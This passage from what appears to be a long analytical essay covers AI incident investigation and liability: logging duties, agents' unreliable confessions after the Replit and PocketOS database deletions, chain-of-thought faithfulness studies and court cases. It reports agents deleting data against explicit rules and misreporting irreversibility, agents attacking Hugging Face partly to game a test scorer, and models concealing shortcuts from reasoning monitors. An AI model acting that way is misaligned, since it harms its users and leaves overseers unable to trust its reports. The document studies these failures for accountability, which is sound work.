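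Once the logging requirements apply, they will meet only some of an investigator's needs. Article 12 specifies the contents of a log in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, it states what the logs are for and leaves their contents to providers and future technical standards. A company might reasonably conclude that it need not keep the text an agent read or the reasoning the agent wrote, but investigators would need those records to test most of the explanations for the misdirected patient list. The article also does not mention protecting logs from alteration.

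The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. A hospital that rents an agent may control only the log of its clerks' requests, so the hospital and the provider can both comply while holding different parts of the evidence under different retention policies. Authorities can demand logs from the provider if they give reasons. The Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system after a serious incident in ways that could affect the search for causes. These rules would help an official investigator considerably, but they give an injured patient no direct right to the logs.

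Six months is long enough for many incidents. OpenAI, for example, had to look back about three months from late July to find the first file that an agent had written to Artifactory. But six months is much too short for a case like Horizon, where subpostmasters were still disputing shortfalls more than a decade later. Many systems also fall outside the duty. The hospital's appointment scheduler would probably not count as high-risk unless it also prioritized emergency patients. The ExploitGym runs would also have been exempt, because the Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market.

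Cars are largely outside these articles as well, since the EU regulates them through separate vehicle law. That law has required an event data recorder in every new car since July 2024. The recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the seconds around a crash. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires another recorder, which logs when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency maneuver. Germany requires companies to delete similar data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

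The United States does not require ordinary cars to have event data recorders, but it regulates what a recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one. The long-standing federal minimum covers the five seconds before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds for future cars and required more frequent measurements. California requires automated vehicles on its roads to save read-only sensor data covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and to preserve it for three years.

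These rules are much more precise than the AI Act's, but they would still have fallen short in two crashes already described. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second recorder would have started too late, and it would not have stored the software's changing classifications. In San Francisco, the most serious failure came after the first impact, when the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian, and a minimum that covers only the time before a collision would leave that out. Investigators had to rely on fuller data that both companies had because their engineers wanted it.

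The records required by the vehicle rules are most useful for establishing whether the person or the machine was in control, which is often what an insurer or a prosecutor most wants to know. Knowing this would have done little to help investigators explain why Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path, and it may encourage people to treat whoever was in control as the whole explanation.

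### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Recording more and keeping it longer would fill most of these gaps, but a full log of an office agent's work contains other people's letters, medical details and passwords. European data-protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and an archive of everything is also an attractive target for thieves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking partly for other agents' transcripts.

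Ezell and colleagues propose keeping full logs for a limited period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer initial period when the agent handles money, uses people's accounts or encounters dangerous information. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest. In 2025, Anthropic already had a broadly similar policy, normally keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days and those that broke its rules for up to two years.

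A short default retention period only works if somebody notices the incident before the logs expire. A 30-day limit would have been enough for the misdirected patient list if the stranger had written back, but not if she had quietly kept the list. Some approved customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, but their data can also do the most harm if it leaks. They could keep the logs themselves, so that an investigator can still find the data without the developer storing it.

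Companies also worry about trade secrets, but METR's visit suggests that this problem is manageable. Wijk and colleagues read raw transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI then removed details such as the number of resets and part of the main model's training history from the published version. This protected the company without keeping the evidence from investigators, but the public had to trust the researchers' assurance that nothing important was missing. A company could make that easier by regularly depositing a digital fingerprint of its logs with an outside body. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents but would later show whether anyone had changed them.

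Storage cost is a weaker reason not to keep text logs than not to keep video. A million tokens, the word fragments that models process, take up about four megabytes. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, they would fit on a phone. Storing continuous video and sensor data from a fleet of cars costs far more, which is one reason recorders save only the moments around a crash. With agents, the greater expense is reading the logs, which took METR $400,000 of computing. But a company can put off that expense until something goes wrong, as long as it has saved the logs.

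Even a cheap, secure and complete log may be useless to the person the system harmed. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that different people need different evidence. A developer needs the detailed sequence of actions and errors, and an auditor needs to know which permissions and policies applied. The patient whose appointment disappeared may need only a notice of what the system did, on whose authority, which organization is responsible and how to challenge it. Giving each of them a separate view of the same record would also expose less private information than giving everyone the full transcript.

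Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only six made clear where a person or policy could stop an action, and only one clearly described a way to contest it. The counts do not establish what companies do in private, and 46 of the sources were research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who build agents have given much more thought to recording what an agent does than to letting outsiders dispute it.

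## Can an automated system explain its own action?

A log records what an AI agent did, and anyone who wants to know why can ask the agent. It will nearly always give a clear answer, often with an apology. How useful that answer is to a forum depends on what kind of explanation it is, because people use "explanation" to mean at least three different things.

Suppose the patient whose urgent appointment was cancelled asks the hospital for an explanation. The vendor could give her a *record of the computation*: the data the model received, the version that ran, and every number it calculated before cancelling her booking. This would be complete, but neither she nor the vendor's engineers could make much sense of it. An engineer could instead give her an *approximation*, a simpler description of the computation made afterward, such as "the model gave low scores to bookings made at short notice".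 She could understand that, but it leaves out most of what the model did and may be wrong about her case. Or the hospital could give her a *justification*, a reason why the cancellation was acceptable, such as "We give away appointments that patients are unlikely to keep, so that others can be seen sooner", though this is a poor reason to cancel an urgent referral. A justification doesn't describe how the model works, and it has to come from somebody who can defend the policy.

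An accident investigator mostly needs the record, so that she can rerun the job and find out what changes the result. A regulator checking whether the scheduler disadvantages older patients can often work with an approximation, as long as somebody has tested it on thousands of bookings. A court needs the record to decide what caused the harm, and the justification to decide whether the hospital acted reasonably. The patient needs the justification, and enough of an approximation to challenge that justification. If she knows that short notice counted against her, she can reply that urgent referrals usually come at short notice. People can easily mistake an agent's answer to "why did you do that?" for all three kinds of explanation, as the cases of two companies that lost databases show.

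### Two confessions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the production database holding his live data. He had declared a code freeze, and an instruction file prohibited further changes without permission. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When prompted, it also rated the episode 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent explained that it had seen an empty database and assumed its change would be safe.

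According to Lemkin, quoted by LatestLY, the agent also said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI's own logs confirmed the deletion was irreversible. A log could confirm that the deletion had happened, but the claim that it was irreversible rested only on the agent's statement.

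PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in a widely read post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

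Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The reply mixes claims that need different kinds of checking. A log can show that nobody asked for the deletion and that the agent never opened the documentation. But a log of commands can't show that the agent "guessed". Only reasoning written before the command could support that claim, and even that would be imperfect evidence. The agent also judges itself more harshly than the facts require. The rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's code history, and deleting a storage volume is not one of them.

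The reply also leaves out most of what made the loss possible. Railway gave its account in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's interface for software carried out the deletion at once, but its dashboard for people delayed deletions by 48 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that Railway had wiped the backups too, but Abdelwahab explains that they only looked unavailable. Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the interface for software.

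Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway gave every token full powers, while Abdelwahab says customers could create narrower ones but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Anyone can settle this by examining Railway's product as it was in April, but not by reading the agent's apology. The apology could do harm if people stop investigating once they have read it. That would be a moral crumple zone in reverse, because the machine's confession would draw attention away from the people who designed the token. Crane looked beyond the apology, and most of his post is about Cursor and Railway.

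### An answer written afterward

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. When Crane asked his question, the model received the conversation so far, probably including the command and its result, and wrote a plausible continuation. It did not look up a stored reason for the command, because the system stores none. This process does not guarantee that the answer matches the calculations behind the earlier action. A different model, given the same conversation, could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything.

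Weick argued that people also construct plausible accounts after the event. But a person usually remembers something of the moment, while an agent works mainly from the transcript, as an outsider would. The agent may therefore describe its commands correctly and still be wrong about why it issued them.

The question also influences the answer. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin had asked the Replit agent for a grovelling letter of apology, so at least some of the contrition was produced on request. Chance also affects the answer. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own abilities slightly differently each time it gets the same prompt.

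An investigator can copy the conversation as it stood just after the deletion, put the question to 20 fresh copies, and then ask another 20 why the deletion was the right thing to do. If the reasons vary with the wording, none of them deserves much weight, and if they stay the same, she has learned only that the model is consistent. The answers are still useful as leads, because a model can read a long transcript quickly and may point to a step she missed. She has to check each one, though, and so do journalists. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

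### Reasoning written before the act

A chain of thought is better evidence than a confession because the model writes it before acting, and the text can influence what the model does next. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what actually drove the answer. The usual test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
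3. If the model switches to C, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These rates are low, but they may be an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing, are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them.

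The largest of these tests had more encouraging results. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably do better.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its earlier result. The increase does not mean the model became more candid, because Young used blunter hints and a looser standard of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed since the first test. Young also graded the same cases in two ways and found that the standard greatly affected the results. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and the other used a keyword search, with a panel of three AI models to decide the unclear cases.

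| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

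Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether mentioning a hint amounts to admitting that it mattered. The keyword search counts any mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A judge who notes that the defendant is his cousin, for example, has not admitted that this affected his verdict. The stricter standard is the right one for assigning responsibility, though the graders' disagreement suggests that it is hard to apply.

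Even when a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, the user may never see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on nearly the same cases, compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to users. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer. The paper identified mentions only by keywords, including words as ordinary as "source" and "consistent". Reasoning is usually much longer than an answer, so it will contain more accidental matches, but the gap is so wide that a better method would probably still find one. A bank customer who receives only the model's final answer may therefore learn much less than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

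Hint tests also check for only one influence, which the researcher already knows about. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) removes that restriction by changing details of a prompt to see which ones alter the model's behavior, then comparing those details with the reasons the model gave. It found further cases in which the reasoning omitted important parts of the decision. Tools for examining the model's internals did not help explain the behavior of the small model tested, Qwen3-8B.

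In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They removed those concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They concluded that reliably judging whether written reasoning is faithful requires a test of cause and effect, and that reading the text, or even finding matching concepts inside the model, is not enough. Few courts could arrange such an experiment, but an investigator can still rerun the job without the suspected cause, as with the misdirected patient list, rather than rely on the model's explanation.

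These results weaken METR's findings about the Hugging Face break-in less than they might seem to. A model can follow a one-sentence hint without writing anything about it, but agents that spend days attacking another company's servers have to write down plans, divide up work and keep track of it. The many passages about the test's scorer are therefore good evidence that agents were studying it. METR's estimate of how many agents had the scorer as their *primary* motive is much weaker, because it depends on which reason each agent emphasized. An admission of a motive is also stronger evidence than the lack of one, so an investigator who finds no suspicious reasoning should not conclude that there was no suspicious motive.

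### Reasons that change with the instructions

Some researchers think a forum can use an agent's stated reasons even if those reasons do not reflect how it reached its decision. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out that a forum in Bovens's sense judges the account an actor offers, not the process behind it. They propose treating the AI system as a "proxy actor" and its rationales as testimony, without implying that it is a person or deserves blame. They then tested what determines that testimony.

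The researchers gave three mid-sized models 100 dilemmas. In one type, a model handling personnel matters discovers that favoritism decided an appointment. It must either process the decision silently or leak the data to the candidate who lost out. Some versions of each model had extra training on norms about fairness and cheating taken from Reddit forums. Others had training on inverted norms, which another AI model had written to favor self-interest.

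Meta's LLaMA originally justified its choices by citing safety rules 40% of the time and moral principles another 40%. After training on the inverted norms, it gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, 85% of the time. When the system prompt stressed honesty and fairness, however, the retrained model cited moral principles every time. With the opposite prompt, the original model gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time.

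These percentages are imprecise because the researchers classified only 180 LLaMA responses across nine conditions, or about 20 per condition, so 85% means 17 responses. The effect also varied between models. With neutral instructions, Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time after the same retraining, while Pixtral often wrote incoherent answers. All the dilemmas were variations on two basic situations, and the models gave single replies instead of working through long tasks as agents do.

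Still, a change this large is hard to dismiss, and it both supports and weakens the case for the proposal. The retrained models repeated phrases from their training data, so stated reasons can help an investigator trace a problem. But they are poor evidence when the company under examination writes the prompt, because it can tell its agent to sound principled. The retrained models also gave the most explicit and consistent accounts of their choices, and the researchers warn that people will find such accounts harder to contest than vague ones. A forum that accepts an agent's rationale as evidence should at least demand the system prompt and the fine-tuning history too.

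### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

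Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the 26% increase fairly measures how many it took, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen much less mention of shortcuts and probably thought the training was working.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The result comes from one small run, and a larger model might react more or less strongly. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere, since penalizing a model for mentioning something teaches it not to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

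Leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee candor either. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A forum should therefore ask the developer whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the chain of thought before relying on it. The developer may not know, because such penalties can be accidental. The same question will matter for OpenAI's plan to extend its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Monitoring is a good way to catch problems, but if OpenAI then trains its models until the monitor stops flagging their reasoning, later investigators will have a record of innocent-looking reasoning and no easy way to tell whether it is accurate.

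### The right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not the model can describe itself. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information this required.

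The EU's Court of Justice largely answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

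In effect, the court asked for a faithful approximation of the computation. The words "actually applied" matter most because they rule out a plausible story that a person or model writes afterward.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but not critical infrastructure. It applies even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output, so it would help some people the GDPR leaves out. But it depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical force before December 2027.

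Neither right would have helped Lemkin or Crane much. The agents deleted data but made no decision about either man based on his personal details, and coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The people who had rented cars through PocketOS's customers did lose personal data, but they would also struggle to claim an explanation because the agent had not assessed them. If the GDPR applied to them, its data breach rules would fit better. These cover accidental loss of personal data and can require a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours and warn the people affected if the risk to them is high.

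Even if the rights had applied, the confessions would not have satisfied them, because nobody has shown that "panic" or a "guess" caused either deletion. The court's idea of asking what would have changed the result is more useful. A narrower token would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have given Crane time to undo it. Railway published the facts behind both points within days, though it had no legal duty to explain the agent's decision. Crane most urgently needed to know whether the data was recoverable, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond.

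The hospital patient would be in a much stronger position. The scheduler used her data to make a decision that had serious consequences for her, and no person was involved, so the GDPR would probably entitle her to an explanation. The vendor could find one by rerunning Friday night's schedule with only her booking date changed, to a month earlier. If the system then kept her appointment, she and the health inspector would know that it had penalized her for being an urgent case.

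## How do courts and regulators decide who must answer?

Suppose the vendor's rerun shows that the scheduler penalized the patient for being an urgent case. She now has her explanation, but to be compensated for her stroke, she must persuade a court that the vendor or the hospital is liable. What she must prove depends on the kind of claim she brings.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where automation makes proof hard |
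|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and took less care than it should have, which caused foreseeable harm | AI development has few settled standards of care, and the defendant holds the records of what it knew |
| Product liability | The product had a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, which caused the harm | A neural network has no broken part to point to, and one wrong output does not prove a defect |
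| Responsibility for one's agents | Somebody working for the defendant did something wrongful on the job | Software has no legal duties, so in law it cannot do anything wrongful |
| Regulatory penalty | The defendant broke a particular rule, often whether or not anyone was hurt | The rule may predate the technology, and the regulator may never hear of the violation |

A claimant can combine these routes. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including two of negligence, two of product liability and four of deceptive or unfair trade practices.

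The patient has a decent negligence claim against the hospital, because its operations director switched off a safeguard without testing the change. Her claim against the vendor is harder to prove, because she would need experts to explain what careful engineers would have done and would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and anyone who sells a scheduler to hospitals can foresee that it will sometimes cancel the wrong appointment. Negligence law avoids much of Matthias's responsibility gap because courts judge the decision to run a risk rather than the machine's particular action.

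Under product liability, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she still has to prove a defect. In many American states, she would have to describe a safer design that the vendor could feasibly have used. She could easily describe one that separates urgent referrals from other late bookings, but describing a safer general-purpose language model would be much harder. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

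The third route works well when a person makes the mistake. If a clerk had carelessly cancelled the appointments, the hospital would be liable even if it had trained and supervised her perfectly. But although engineers call the scheduler an "AI agent", it is not an agent in the legal sense, which requires a person or an organization. It owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot breach one, and there is no wrong by the scheduler for the hospital to be liable for. Patients may therefore have more to prove when a hospital replaces a clerk with software. A court could fix this by asking whether the cancellations would have been careless if a clerk had made them.

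### "A remarkable submission"

Companies have occasionally tried to use a machine's lack of legal status to their advantage. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward, but another page of the airline's website contradicted this. The airline refused the discount, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued there that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot".

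The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees.

The case's importance for AI is often overstated. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the tribunal barely explained why the airline had been careless. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about the chatbot. The airline might have done better by describing how it tested the chatbot and arguing that a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the company has been careful. Sookman also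 cites a later report that the chatbot did not use AI.

An American appeals court applied the same principle in 1972, in a case that Sookman cites, when it held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had renewed. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", the court wrote, reasoning that a computer follows its programmers' directions. That reasoning is weaker for a learning system, because its programmers may not know what it will do. The tribunal's reasoning in *Moffatt* is stronger here because it depends on who put the chatbot in front of customers, and a company controls whether to do that even when it can't predict what the chatbot will say.

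California has turned the principle into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law was a precaution, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee said in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defense, and it described only one attempt, by Air Canada.

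Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about how the AI behaved. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So the hospital's vendor cannot argue that the scheduler acted by itself, but a competent lawyer can easily recast that defense as a permitted one, that nobody could have foreseen what the scheduler would do.

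AB 316 still has some effect. In negligence cases, an unforeseeable act by a third party can break the chain of causation and free the defendant from liability. The statute stops a company from arguing that its own software was that third party. It does not make anything easier for the patient to prove, as one of the bill's supporters told the committee.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event on September 25 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. He said that companies had sometimes blamed a system for escaping human control, but the system's records later showed that it had followed instructions. He wants to use the commission's existing powers, and suggested that its power to act against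 companies that don't report data breaches might extend to AI developers.

Ferguson's factual claim is wrong about the Hugging Face break-in. In METR's transcripts, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. The claim is also a risky basis for liability, because a company could escape liability by producing an instruction that the agent had disobeyed. Access is a better test than instructions, because somebody always chose to grant it. PocketOS's coding agent broke its written rules when it deleted the company's database but, as Brinsa notes, never exceeded the access it had been given.

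These remarks are not law, and Ferguson's record suggests he would apply them narrowly. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its AI could do. Under him, the FTC is more likely to act on what a company knew or told its customers than on what its model could do.

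### A third of the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court blamed both the driver and Tesla. George McGee, the distracted driver in the Key Largo crash, settled with Dillon Angulo, who was injured, and with the family of Naibel Benavides Leon, who was killed. Angulo and the family then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of a manufacturing flaw and negligent misrepresentation before trial, leaving two product liability claims, one for unsafe design and one for inadequate warning. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic but let drivers use it anywhere, did little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, had accepted responsibility, and would have crashed any car on sale in 2019.

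On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla said a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would have reduced them to about $128 million and the total to roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs said the cap was three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, or $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and left the full amount in place. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

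The jurors agreed on 33% after hearing the evidence, without using a formula, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60%. Two California juries had sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, but the people suing in those cases had been inside the car, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who never chose to rely on Autopilot. The Miami jurors blamed McGee twice as much as Tesla, which resembles what Awad and colleagues found when a person and a machine both make mistakes, although McGee's foot was on the accelerator and one verdict can't confirm an experiment.

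Dividing fault is still better than having to pick one culprit. The criminal case after the Tempe crash ended with a conviction for Rafaela Vasquez but not for Uber. In Miami, the jury could find that McGee had behaved badly without excusing Tesla. Tesla's percentage of fault does not explain most of what it owes, however. More than four-fifths of the total is punitive damages, which depend on how badly the company behaved. In principle, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Tesla was careless, but evidence of what it knew and did was worth far more to them than the defect itself.

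### Europe's new product rules

European Union member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will govern many systems for years.

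The revised directive also covers products that change after they are sold. A manufacturer that still controls its product is liable for a bad update or a missing security fix. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A developer will therefore struggle to argue that its system was fine when released and only learned harmful behavior later.

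The largest change concerns evidence. Suppose the hospital is in Germany and bought its scheduler in 2027. The patient's claim against the vendor would go roughly like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the vendor fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the scheduler was defective. The court presumes the same if the scheduler broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
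3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes such an injury.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the model is so complex, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court presumes the rest.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the directive, a company that fails to hand over evidence after a court order faces a presumption of defect regardless of intent, whereas the American rule on lost evidence depends on intent.

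The directive also doesn't let a manufacturer pay an injured person less because a third party was partly at fault. If the Miami jury had applied that rule, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo the whole $129 million and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. It would have owed no punitive damages, which the directive does not provide. European courts also award much less for pain and grief, so the total would have been far smaller than $129 million.

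The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. It does not cover a person unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm, or PocketOS, which lost business data. It applies mainly to those who make or import a product, not to those who only use it. The patient could sue the vendor, but the director's decision to remove the approval step would probably fall outside the directive, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under ordinary German law.

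A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with that claim. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, European law now makes it easier to sue the company that built a system than the one that used it carelessly.

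Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defense. General knowledge counts, not just what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. The defense leaves a smaller version of Matthias's gap, because a developer may owe nothing for a fault it could not have known about.

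### California against OpenAI

None of these European rules would help Hugging Face, because it is a company, its losses were professional, and the main model that attacked it was an experimental system that OpenAI had not put on the market. In the United States, public officials have taken the lead.

State attorneys general began by asking OpenAI to preserve its records. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They listed eleven kinds of material to keep, including any staff complaints about safeguards and anything that identified employees who knew about the intrusion. They also told the company not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to stop such hacking tests until it could show that it could control them. The letter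 relied on news reports and doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a company that deletes evidence after receiving such a letter risks penalties in court. The letter also covers the staff decisions that METR had agreed not to examine.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list further inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and a coalition of state attorneys general, as well as separate investigations in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. A public-interest law nonprofit also sued OpenAI in a California court, arguing that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

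California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their protections for testing, put them in a flawed environment, and "ignored or missed" signs in the following weeks that they had got out. The state claims that OpenAI was a public nuisance because it endangered the public, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices.

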